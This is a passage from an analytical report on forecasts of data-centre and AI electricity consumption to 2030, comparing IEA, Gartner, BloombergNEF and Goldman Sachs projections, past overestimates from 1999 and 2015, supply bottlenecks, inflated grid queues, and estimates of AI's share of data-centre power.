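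Other forecasts cover only the United States, mostly in gigawatts. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (July 2026) forecasts 118 GW of US data centre capacity in 2030, 52% more than the company forecast the previous December. S&P Global (2026) expects data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, to need about 183 GW from the US grid.

| Forecaster | Date | Scope | Value for 2030 | Its previous forecast |
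|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2026 | World | 950 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Deloitte, cited by Tanner and colleagues | by April 2026 | World | 1,065 TWh | |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | World | about 1,100 TWh (interpolated) | |
| Gartner | June 2026 | World | over 1,200 TWh | 980 TWh |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Wallstreetcn | February 2026 | World | about 1,316 TWh | about 1,130 TWh |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by 赵 | September 2026 | World | 2.7 times the 2025 level | 2.17 times |
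| GlobalData, in Power Technology | June 2026 | World | 3 times an earlier level | |
| 451 Research, reported by Grama | November 2025 | World, with cryptocurrency mining | 1,587 TWh (low-end case) | |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by 赵 | September 2026 | US | 108 GW of demand | 83 GW |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | 118 GW of capacity | about 78 GW |
| S&P Global | April 2026 | US, with cryptocurrency mining | 183 GW of grid power | 117 GW |

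Every revision in the table is upwards, and recent forecasts of capacity have turned out too low. US capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast, according to Utility Dive, an American trade publication. S&P Global had expected data centres to need 58 GW from the US grid by then, but they needed 64.4 GW. If forecasters have been underestimating construction, the next revisions may well be upwards too.

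But the revisions are not independent, because forecasters follow many of the same announcements. BloombergNEF raised its forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of US projects since December. Both misses also concern capacity. Consumption in 2025 was close to what Gartner and the IEA had expected, although their figures are estimates too.

US forecasts also vary widely. Utility Dive reports that outside estimates of US data centre capacity in 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW, with BloombergNEF's near the middle. At a load of 48%, 100 GW would use about 420 TWh a year, roughly what the IEA expects all US data centres to use in 2030.

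Most of these forecasters have something to sell. Gartner advises companies on their computing, and in its June release it urged them to secure grid access and invest in efficient cooling. Goldman Sachs is an investment bank, and in its February report it was optimistic about shares in companies that supply data centres with power. S&P Global, GlobalData and BloombergNEF sell research to investors and energy companies. In its November report, commissioned by the charity Bloomberg Philanthropies, BloombergNEF argued for getting clean power to data centres faster. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, since clients who pay for forecasts want them to be accurate, but a high figure does attract attention and customers.

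AI developers have a more direct interest because they need permission and power for new sites. Tanner and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said the US AI sector will need 50 GW of new capacity by 2028. They also cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who told Congress that data centres would need 96 GW more by 2030.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the US government centre whose method the IEA uses, has no such interest, and it has also published high numbers. Tanner and colleagues recount that in a 2024 report it projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The middle of that range, about 450 TWh, is more than the 426 TWh the IEA expects for the United States in 2030. However, the range is wide, and the IEA's figure falls well inside it.

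Some earlier forecasts were too high. Tanner and colleagues cite predictions made by 2022 that AI could use as much as 20% of the world's energy by 2025, and an estimate that data centres could use nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026. Gartner, whose 2030 forecast is among the higher ones, now expects them to use 565 TWh in 2026.

### Spending, construction and chip sales

The argument for a higher figure relies heavily on money that companies have already spent or budgeted. Based on figures in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the increase planned by five large technology companies would take their investment to more than $700 billion in 2026. 赵 reports that Goldman Sachs expects the biggest cloud companies to invest $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.1 trillion in 2029, up from its previous forecasts of $1.2 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

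These sums can be compared with the forecasts using a rough price for computing equipment. Alex Stoewer, chief executive of Greenlight, told Grama that a data centre tenant spends about $30,000 per kilowatt on equipment, which is $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, equipment would cost about $670 billion a year in the IEA's Base Case, which adds about 22 GW a year, and about $1.1 trillion a year in Gartner's forecast, which adds 37 GW. The spending planned for 2026 is therefore about enough for the IEA's path, and the spending Goldman Sachs expects from 2027 would be more than enough for Gartner's.

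This calculation leaves out several factors. Investment budgets also pay for land, buildings and power equipment, and some new servers replace old ones. Ordinary servers cost much less per kilowatt than AI servers, and companies outside the biggest few also buy equipment. If chip prices rise, the same money will buy fewer gigawatts. The biggest companies may also be unable to keep raising their spending. In February, before its latest increase, Goldman Sachs already expected investment and research to take up 87% of the big cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn.

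Construction schedules also suggest a higher total. US data centres added 8.5 GW of capacity in 2025, and Goldman Sachs found 13.6 GW scheduled for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, the American Public Power Association reports. In November the bank said another 52 GW could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The US alone would then add about 102 GW from 2026 to 2028, while the IEA's Base Case has the whole world adding 112 GW in five years. Unless the definitions differ greatly, the Base Case can only be right if many of these projects open late or never, or if very little is built elsewhere. The shortages that led the IEA to cut its Lift-Off Case could delay many of the projects.

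Developers are trying to get around slow grid connections by building their own gas-fired power plants. Zhao reports that Goldman Sachs expects about 30 GW of such plants by 2030, meeting around a fifth of data centres' demand. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes their appeal to the "huge financial rewards" of getting a site running quickly. A forecast that assumed data centres could grow only as fast as the grid could connect them would leave out this electricity.

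BloombergNEF's July outlook includes a second scenario with still higher demand, based on the data-centre capacity that expected sales of AI chips would require. Without other constraints, the world would add as much as 325 GW for AI servers alone between 2023 and 2033. At a load of 48%, those servers would use nearly 1,370 TWh a year, more than all data centres would use in 2035 in the IEA's Base Case.

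BloombergNEF uses this scenario as an upper bound. For the United States, the scenario implies 42 GW more capacity in 2030 than BloombergNEF expects developers to build, and 63 GW more in 2033. BloombergNEF lists several ways the gap could close. Developers could build faster than they ever have, which would raise electricity use, or buyers could order fewer chips, which would lower it. More of the chips could go to other countries, which would leave the world total about the same. Operators could replace old chips sooner, so many of the new ones would run on power that existing sites already use.

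### Why computing grows faster than electricity use

Each generation of chips does more computing with the same power, so electricity use rises more slowly than computing capacity. Wallstreetcn reports Goldman Sachs's figures for servers from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. When training models, the latest generation, Vera Rubin, does 16% more computing per unit of maximum power than its predecessor, Blackwell. Across four generations, this measure has risen by more than 650%, to at least 7.5 times its original level. An operator could get ten times the computing of the oldest generation with about a third more power.

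Each generation of server also draws more power than the last. A Vera Rubin server's maximum is 68% higher than a Blackwell server's, and across the four generations the maximum has risen by more than 250%, to at least 3.5 times its original level. One new server can therefore do about 26 times (7.5 × 3.5) as much computing as one from the oldest generation. Forecasts of electricity use need to be based on the 3.5-fold increase in power. Scaling electricity use in line with computing would give far too high a figure, and counting servers at the old power rating would give one far too low.

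The 16% gain from the latest generation is small compared with earlier gains. If later chips bring similarly small gains, electricity use will follow computing more closely than it has so far, which would make the higher forecasts more likely. A company that wanted to double its computing by adding Vera Rubin servers to a Blackwell site would need to raise the site's maximum power by 86%.

Demand also depends heavily on which servers companies choose for inference. Goldman Sachs assumes these will draw less power on average than training servers, but it has raised its estimate because companies are using more high-power servers to answer requests. Its analysts saw 2026 as an important year for learning whether inference would spread mainly on low-power servers, or whether reasoning models and automation would push it onto higher-power ones.

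## The case that demand will be lower

Forecasters have repeatedly overestimated how much electricity computers would use, sometimes by several times. That record is one reason to expect data centres to use less than 945 TWh in 2030. Another is that developers may not get the chips, grid connections and money they need to build as fast as planned. Both are stronger reasons to doubt the forecasts of 1,200 TWh and above than to doubt the IEA's Base Case.

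### The 1999 forecast for the internet

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity. They estimated that making and running all computers took 13%, and projected that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. Their article opens Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection of letters and emails in which Lovins, an energy researcher at the Rocky Mountain Institute, and others disputed the numbers.

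Huber and Mills assumed that a personal computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts. Two scientists from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their co-signatories replied that a computer and monitor used about 150 watts. Huber and Mills's article also says that a 1,000-watt machine running 12 hours a week uses about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but the correct figure is 624.

Mills had set out the full calculation in a report for the Greening Earth Society, a pro-coal group. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues checked it for the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999) and cut his total of 295 TWh to about an eighth. The table shows the five largest items they corrected.

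| | Mills | Koomey and colleagues | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh | 19 kilowatts per machine with cooling, instead of 250 |
| Web servers | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh | One server can host many websites |
| Office computers | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh | 200 watts instead of 1,000 for most machines |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh | Most exchanges are far smaller than Mills assumed |
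| Home computers | 31 TWh | 5 TWh | 200 watts, and fewer hours online |

Mills had assumed that a typical mainframe used almost as much power as the Berkeley laboratory's new supercomputer, which had about 600 processors. He had also treated a count of websites as a count of servers.

The memo covered only current use, not the growth forecast. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all US office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of the country's electricity, including the electricity used to make it. He also cited government figures showing that growth in electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year before 1995 to 2.1% afterwards, as internet use grew rapidly. The forecast of half the grid's electricity was far too high. Even in 2023, data centres used 4.4% of US electricity, according to Berkeley figures that Tanner and colleagues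 cite. That figure excludes home and office computers, but including them would not bring the total close to half.

### Forecasts based on data traffic

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, researchers at the Swedish arm of the Chinese technology company Huawei, published a better-documented set of high forecasts in 2015. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* projected that, in the worst case, communication technology could use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. That figure included televisions, phones, networks and the manufacture of equipment as well as data centres.

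*Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports a projection that data centres alone would use 3 to 13% of world electricity in 2030, with 2,967 TWh, or 7.5%, in the middle scenario. The middle figure is about three times the IEA's current projection, while the lowest, 3%, is about the same.

Andrae and Edler started from the electricity used per unit of data traffic, assumed that it would fall by a fixed percentage each year, and multiplied it by the traffic they expected:

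electricity after n years = electricity at the start × (1 + traffic growth)ⁿ × (1 − efficiency gain)ⁿ

Over 20 years, the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. They expected data-centre traffic to grow by about 25% a year. If efficiency improves by 5% a year, their worst case for data centres, electricity use rises about 31-fold in 20 years. It rises about 10-fold at 10%, just over threefold at 15%, and not at all at 20%.

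Efficiency gains in the 2010s were close to the last of those rates. Tanner and colleagues note that data centres' workloads nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019 while their power demand stayed roughly flat, so electricity use per workload fell by more than a fifth each year. Workloads and traffic are different measures, but a forecast that assumed efficiency gains of 5 or 10% a year was bound to be far too high for that period.

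Electricity use also does not follow data traffic very closely. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that a network device draws power according to the number and speed of its ports, regardless of how much data passes through them. He calls it a common error to project future consumption from past energy use per unit of data.

Eric Masanet and colleagues avoided that error in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), published in *Science*. Its abstract calls several often-cited earlier analyses "simplistic". They counted the equipment installed in data centres and estimated how much power it used, allowing for the move to larger and better-run sites. According to the Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), they found that data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, which was 1% of the world's electricity and only 6% more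 than in 2010. Use grew by 0.7% a year during a decade in which video streaming and cloud computing became common.

Andrae has since lowered his forecasts. Journalists at the trade publication DatacenterDynamics traced claims from 2021 that computing could use 8% or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, and found that he also thought those figures were too high. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae, Huawei Technologies*, the old numbers still often appear out of context.

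### The forecast of 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026

Enough time has passed to check a more recent forecast, the estimate in Tanner and colleagues that data centres could use nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026. That figure matches the top of the range in the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, which ran from 620 to 1,050 TWh with a base case of "just over 800 TWh", as quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The range also covered cryptocurrency mining, which the agency's current projections leave out.

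The IEA made the high figure easy to misread by writing in its online summary, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, that data centres' consumption "could reach more than 1 000 TWh in 2026" without giving the range or the base case. DatacenterDynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* correctly called this a worst case, but Tanner and colleagues presented the 1,050 TWh as "one estimate" of data centres' consumption.

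Current estimates for 2026 are about 555 TWh on the IEA's path and 565 TWh from Gartner. Adding the 125 TWh that the IEA estimates cryptocurrency mining used in 2023 gives 680 to 690 TWh, on roughly the same scope as the old forecast.

| | 2026, with cryptocurrency | Growth per year from 460 TWh in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| *Electricity 2024*, top of range | 1,050 TWh | 23% |
| *Electricity 2024*, base case | just over 800 TWh | 15% |
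| Current estimates plus mining | 680 to 690 TWh | about 10.5% |
| *Electricity 2024*, bottom of range | 620 TWh | 8% |

The IEA's old base case was therefore about 15% too high, and the top of its range was more than 50% too high. The base case would be right only if cryptocurrency mining used about 240 TWh, nearly twice the 2023 estimate. However, this comparison is between estimates, and 451 Research's figure of 860 TWh for 2025 would make the base case too low.

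The growth rates in the table are also close to those in current forecasts. The IEA now expects data centres' electricity use to grow by 14% a year until 2030, and Gartner expects 22%. If the Base Case turned out to be as far off as the one in *Electricity 2024*, data centres would use about 810 TWh in 2030, or 2.4% of the world's electricity, which would be a plausible and modest shortfall. A forecast of growth at a rate like Gartner's has already proved too high once this decade.

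### Why growth is faster than in the 2010s

Past errors are weaker evidence against the current projections than they first appear. Mills started from an estimate of existing use that was far too high, and Andrae and Edler extrapolated from traffic. The IEA counts servers, as Masanet and colleagues did, and its method comes from the laboratory where Koomey worked when he corrected Mills. Koomey was also one of the outside reviewers of the IEA's April 2026 update. But the IEA still has to forecast how many servers companies will buy, and that forecast could be too high or too low.

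Growth has also accelerated. Masanet and colleagues estimated that data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, and the IEA estimated 415 TWh for 2024, which implies growth of about 12.5% a year. That rate is approximate because the two estimates come from different models, but it is many times the 0.7% a year of the previous eight years. In 2025 growth reached 17%. A forecast for the 2020s based on the flat 2010s would also have been far too low.

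This is partly because operators have already made many of the easiest savings. In the 2010s they moved a great deal of work from small server rooms to large cloud sites, which have busier servers and much lower overhead. They can make that move only once for each piece of work. If every data centre in the world matched the overhead ratio of 1.10 that the IEA projects for hyperscale sites in 2030, data centres would use 805 TWh instead of 945 TWh to run the same computing equipment. That 15% saving would require every company to run its sites as efficiently as Google or Amazon. Fuller use of servers and better chips and software could save more, but cutting overhead alone can't offset another doubling of demand.

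### Shortages of equipment and grid connections

The stronger reason to expect a lower figure is that companies may be unable to build everything they want by 2030. In many places, connecting a new site to the grid takes five to ten years, according to the IEA. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take two to three years to arrive. The IEA also says that several governments and grid operators have placed moratoriums on new data centres while they work through applications. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 megawatts.

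Gas turbines are also scarce, and a new order could take about five years to arrive. US buyers ordered roughly 54 GW of them in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total, so worldwide orders must have been around 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. Most of the orders were not for data centres, which have to compete for turbines with utilities serving other customers. After years of weak sales, manufacturers are expanding cautiously, mostly inside their existing factories. Siemens Energy, for example, plans to expand from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 30 GW a year by 2028–2030.

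The tightest limit on AI servers is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip and supplies it with data. The leading systems held less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and the IEA expects them to hold more than 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

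Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. The Base Case fits under that limit, with companies adding about 20 GW a year by 2030. Gartner forecasts that total data-centre capacity will grow by 28 GW in 2026, which is possible under the limit because the total includes cooling and ordinary servers. But its forecast then requires an average of about 40 GW a year until 2030, so memory production would have to rise substantially soon after 2027.

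Chip factories also need helium to cool their equipment. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of theirs from the Gulf. When the IEA published its update, these chipmakers were using stocks and other suppliers to keep production going, and the agency had not changed its projection in response to the disruption.

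### Local opposition and finance

Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. At the IEA's price of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for an advanced AI site, $98 billion would pay for about 2 to 2.5 GW, more than a quarter of the capacity that US data centres added in all of 2025. Some of those projects will open later or in another town, so the permanent loss is probably smaller. Opposition could also cost the industry some of the tax breaks that at least 37 US states offered in late 2025.

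Money could run short even where residents and grid operators agree. The IEA estimates that the growth it projects will cost $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. They issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and further growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders still expect AI to be profitable.

Investors had become warier by early 2026. The market value of "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, more than doubled between March and October 2025 but had lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. The largest cloud companies' shares stagnated over the winter. In China, senior officials including the president warned against overinvestment, and developers cancelled many projects.

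None of this had yet reduced planned spending in the United States, where the biggest companies announced large increases for 2026. A fall in share prices takes time to affect electricity use, because companies have already paid for the servers they will install over the following months and will keep running those they own. A financial crisis in 2027 would therefore lower the 2030 total much more than one in 2029. The IEA's Headwinds Case, which combines weaker finance with construction delays, still reaches 833 TWh in 2030.

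### Why project queues overstate demand

Requests for grid connections have grown much faster than data centres themselves. The Texas queue grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW.

Developers often apply for grid connections in several places for one data centre, because they don't know which grid operator will connect them first. They also ask for more power than they need, because extra grid capacity is hard to get later. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, found that the hyperscale sites it examined used on average 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year, while smaller colocation sites used 57%. Other projects are never built.

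These effects multiply. Suppose a developer wants one data centre with a 1 GW connection and applies for it in three regions. The queues then contain 3 GW of requests, or 26 TWh a year at full load. Even though the project goes ahead, the developer builds only one site and uses 57 to 75% of its connection, so it consumes 5 to 6.6 TWh a year, a fifth to a quarter of the 26 TWh.

Grid operators' forecasts can contain the same errors. The IEA warns that PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, including Virginia's cluster of data centres, may have counted duplicate and speculative requests in its projections. PJM has lowered its near-term projections for 2026 from the previous year's forecast, but its long-term projections are still rising.

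Texas electricity traders also seem to doubt the queue. In March 2026, the prices they agreed for power to be delivered up to 2030 were fairly flat, apart from the usual seasonal swings. Prices would probably have been rising steeply if traders had expected most of the 230 GW to arrive. But flat prices could also mean that traders expect new solar farms, wind farms and batteries to keep up with demand.

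Regulators are trying to remove projects that are unlikely to happen. Some now ask developers for larger deposits and connect ready projects first. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed measures such as minimum bills for up to 20 years and fees for closing early. A company that must pay for a connection whether or not it uses it has less reason to reserve more connections than it needs.

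Inflated queues matter most for forecasts that rely on announced projects, such as BloombergNEF's for the United States, and less for the IEA's, which starts from server shipments. But the IEA's Base Case still depends on many of the planned sites opening. In it, the world's data-centre capacity doubles by 2030, and the IEA finds that commercial capacity would "at least double" if developers completed every project planned at the start of 2026. Developers will announce more projects before 2030, so the Base Case could be reached despite some cancellations, but that would be hard if most of the current projects failed.

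### On-site gas power

The gas plants developers are building to get around slow grid connections could reach a capacity of 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, according to the IEA. That is less than the roughly 30 GW Goldman Sachs expects.

The on-site gas plants can't reliably supply their full capacity, because a turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time and data centres need power almost without interruption. A 1 GW site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. After allowing for these spare turbines, the IEA estimates that the plants could serve 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. That is equivalent to 8 to 18% of the 112 GW of capacity the Base Case adds by 2030, so on-site gas would ease the grid shortage but not end it.

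Many of the planned gas plants may never run. Developers have more than 70 GW of on-site gas capacity in development worldwide and have proposed another 21 GW, but only about 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2025, nearly 90% of that capacity was at sites where work had not started, and a year later the figure was still 75%. The completed share stayed at about 5%.

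Gas plants alone also respond too slowly for AI computing. In one documented case, the load of a block of AI training servers jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a typical small turbine needs about five minutes to start and reach full output. Operators have to add batteries or other storage to cover the difference.

Cost is less of an obstacle. On-site power using less reliable turbines costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas and Louisiana. At the 70% load the IEA assumes, each kilowatt of demand uses about 6.1 megawatt-hours a year, so paying $200 instead of $60 adds around $860 a year. A developer spending at least $40,000 per kilowatt on an advanced AI site will often accept the extra cost to open a year or two earlier.

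Developers can't easily buy turbines. If they have to wait five years for one, generating their own power may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection. Those who ordered early will benefit most, and a developer starting in late 2026 would probably get little power from a new large turbine before 2030.

### Delays and growth after 2030

The IEA says data centres' electricity use accelerated in 2025 "even with tightening bottlenecks". Shortages have therefore slowed growth without stopping it. Because of them, the agency lowered its Lift-Off Case for 2030 but not its Base Case. It gave the same central outlook in a June presentation and a slightly higher figure in November.

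*The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a former US State Department official who reviewed the agency's 2025 report, also reads the unchanged Base Case as a sign that demand remains strong. On this view, companies want more data centres than they can build, so a modest fall in demand for AI might only shorten the queue to build them. Electricity use would fall below the projection if demand dropped sharply or if the shortages were worse than the IEA assumed.

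The second possibility would mostly postpone consumption. If the whole Base Case ran one year late, data centres would use about 830 TWh in 2030, or 2.5% of the world's electricity, and would reach 950 TWh in 2031. Since the IEA expects the shortages to ease after 2030, consumption could be well below 945 TWh that year and then grow unusually fast in the early 2030s as delayed sites opened.

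## How much of data-centre electricity is used by AI

AI used between a fifth and a third of data-centre electricity in 2025. The lower figure covers only the servers built for AI, and the higher one adds the cooling and other equipment that supports them. The UN University report's 2025 figure of 93 TWh covers only the servers, but its 2030 figure of 378 TWh probably includes some of the supporting equipment.

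### Where the 93 and 378 terawatt-hours come from

The 93 TWh is Gartner's November 2025 figure for AI-optimised servers, but Aczel and colleagues describe it as the electricity used by "AI workloads", which could include any AI task on any machine. 93 TWh is about 0.3% of the electricity the world used in 2025.

The 378 TWh for AI in 2030 is 40% of the IEA's 945 TWh for data centres, and about 1.1% of world electricity. Using the Associated Press's mistaken total of 935 TWh would give 374 TWh, which is practically the same.

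The 40% is harder to trace, although UN University cites the IEA's 2025 report for it. Gartner also had a figure for 2030, 432 TWh or 44% of the total, so UN University could have used Gartner's figures for both years. AI's use would then have grown by a factor of 4.6 instead of 4.1.

Two IEA figures allow a rough check. According to *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), the IEA estimated that AI systems used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. That is about 62 TWh. The IEA also projected that electricity use by accelerated servers would grow by 30% a year. At that rate, AI's use would reach about 300 TWh in 2030, or 32% of the 945 TWh projected for all data centres. Adding overhead at the IEA's projected world average of 29% gives about 388 TWh, or 41%.

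The 40% therefore fits the IEA's projection if it includes overhead, which the 93 TWh figure for 2025 leaves out. In that case, AI's apparent fourfold growth is partly due to the 2030 figure covering more equipment. Adding overhead at the IEA's 2025 average raises the 93 TWh to about 128 TWh, which makes the growth to 378 TWh about threefold.

### What "AI's share" can mean

The simplest measure of AI's electricity use is the electricity that AI-optimised servers draw. Gartner uses this measure, and the IEA's category of accelerated servers is similar. It is also the easiest to estimate, because sales figures are available. But it leaves out the cooling, power equipment, storage and network connections that the servers need to run.

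Including the electricity used by AI's share of supporting equipment gives a better estimate of how much data centres would save if they stopped running AI. However, this requires deciding how much of a shared cooling system's electricity use to attribute to AI.

The IEA also publishes figures for AI-focused data centres, which are facilities designed mainly for AI. These figures include everything in the building, even ordinary servers, but exclude AI servers in general-purpose data centres.

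Another method would be to count the electricity used by AI tasks wherever they run, which is what "AI workloads" literally means. This would include a spam filter on an ordinary server but not a weather simulation on an AI chip. Nobody publishes a world total on this basis. The closest figure is from Google, whose researchers reported in 2022 that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021.

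Graphics processors also run scientific simulations and render film effects, so counting all their electricity as AI's somewhat overstates AI's use. The IEA says only that AI adoption "mainly" drives the electricity use of accelerated servers. Leaving out small AI models that run on ordinary processors understates AI's use, and there are no published estimates of the size of either error.

Aczel and colleagues count chatbots as AI, but also the systems that recommend videos and products and those behind search engines. Many of these are older than ChatGPT, so the 93 TWh covers more than generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images.

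### Adding overhead to the servers

Gartner's June 2026 forecast shows how much the choice of measure matters. It divides data centres' electricity into conventional servers, AI-optimised servers, and "Cooling and other Infrastructure". In 2025 the AI-optimised servers used 95 TWh out of 447 TWh, or 21%. They used 33% of the electricity that went to servers. If they were also responsible for 33% of the 159 TWh that went to infrastructure, AI's total was:

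95 TWh + (33% × 159 TWh) = 147 TWh

AI's share of all data-centre electricity would then be 33% instead of 21%. The table repeats the calculation for the next two years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimised servers | 95 TWh | 175 TWh | 258 TWh |
| Conventional servers | 193 TWh | 195 TWh | 200 TWh |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 TWh | 195 TWh | 243 TWh |
| AI servers as a share of all data-centre electricity | 21% | 31% | 37% |
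| AI servers as a share of server electricity | 33% | 47% | 56% |
| AI servers with proportional overhead | 147 TWh | 267 TWh | 395 TWh |

On this basis AI would use about 395 TWh in 2027, more than the 378 TWh the UN University report projects for 2030. The servers alone would use 258 TWh in 2027. Gartner expects their consumption to grow by 48% that year, and even if growth then halved, they would pass 378 TWh in 2029.

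The proportional split of overhead is an assumption, because Gartner does not say how much of the infrastructure serves AI. AI servers may need less than a proportional share, since many are in new, efficient buildings. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale centre and over 30% in an inefficient enterprise one, according to the IEA. If overhead added 20% to the AI servers' use, AI's total would be 114 TWh in 2025 and 310 TWh in 2027, still below 378 TWh.

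However, Gartner's growth figures suggest that the proportional split is about right. Between 2025 and 2027, electricity use rises by 163 TWh for AI-optimised servers, 7 TWh for conventional servers and 84 TWh for infrastructure. Nearly all the extra infrastructure use must therefore be for AI, at about 0.5 kWh for each extra kWh that AI servers use. Across all servers in 2025, infrastructure used an average of 0.55 kWh per kWh of server use. A ratio of 0.5 would put AI's total for 2027 at about 387 TWh.

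The 20% and the 50% probably cover different equipment. Gartner does not list storage and networks separately, so its infrastructure figure presumably includes them, while an overhead ratio normally covers only cooling, power equipment and the rest of the building.

### AI-focused data centres

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. It is projected to reach 465 TWh in 2030 (Spencer Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*), which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. These sites' share of data-centre electricity use would rise from 32% to 49%, and they would account for two-thirds of its growth.

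If Aczel and colleagues had used this projection, their AI figure for 2030 would have been 23% higher, but it would have measured the electricity used by buildings instead of by AI workloads. The IET, a British engineering institution, treated the projection for buildings as a measure of AI demand when it reported that the IEA expected "AI-specific demand" to triple.

The IEA estimated that AI systems used about 62 TWh in 2024, while its figure of 50% growth in 2025 implies that AI-focused data centres used about 103 TWh in 2024. Overhead would explain roughly 25 TWh of the difference. The rest must be other equipment in those buildings, or a change in the agency's estimates between the two reports.

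Tripling in five years works out at about 25% a year, half the growth rate of 2025. Gartner expects much faster growth in the short term, with AI-optimised servers using 84% more electricity in 2026. Gartner counts AI servers that companies install in general-purpose data centres, which the IEA's category excludes, and this could explain part of the gap. But Gartner's category also grew by 84% in 2025 while the IEA's grew by 50%, and the different definitions seem unlikely to explain all of that difference.

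### An estimate from chip production

*Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the journal Joule by a researcher at VU Amsterdam, estimates AI's electricity use from the number of chips that factories could make. Nearly every advanced AI chip is packaged together with high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this packaging. Its packaging capacity therefore limits how many AI chips the world can produce.

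Analysts estimated that TSMC could package about 126,500 wafers, the silicon discs that hold many chips, in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia used 44% of this capacity in the first year and 48% in the second. One wafer is enough for 28 or 29 of Nvidia's most common chips at the time, so de Vries-Gao estimated, for example, that the company made as many as 3.3 million Hopper chips in 2024. Each can draw up to 700 watts.

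Adding up the chips that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could have made in both years gave 3.8 GW. The two companies used 57% of TSMC's capacity, and scaling up to include everyone else gave 6.7 GW. The other parts of a server add at least 79%, which brought the total to 12.0 GW. De Vries-Gao then assumed that the machines would run at 65% of their maximum power and that overhead would add 20%:

12.0 GW × 65% × 1.2 = 9.4 GW

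Over a year that comes to 82 TWh, or 20% of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimated for all data centres in 2024. The figure for Nvidia and AMD alone is 46 TWh, or 11%.

Scaling up from two companies to the whole industry is weak because much of the remaining capacity went to chips that Google designs for itself, and Google had not published their size or power use. The assumption that servers draw 65% of their maximum power is also uncertain. De Vries-Gao tested values from 55 to 75%, along with overhead of 10 to 30%, and the extremes give about 64 and 102 TWh. If the 65% instead describes how much of their computing capacity the servers use, their power draw would be higher, because idle servers also need power. The IEA's formula would put it at about 77% of the maximum, and AI's total at 97 TWh.

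The 82 TWh is best understood as AI's yearly rate of electricity use at the end of 2024, since it leaves out chips made in 2025. Without overhead, the rate is 68 TWh. Gartner's figures imply that AI-optimised servers used 52 TWh in 2024 and 95 TWh in 2025, so their yearly rate around the turn of the year would have been about 70 TWh. The two estimates agree closely despite using very different methods, although both depend on what market analysts believe about the industry.

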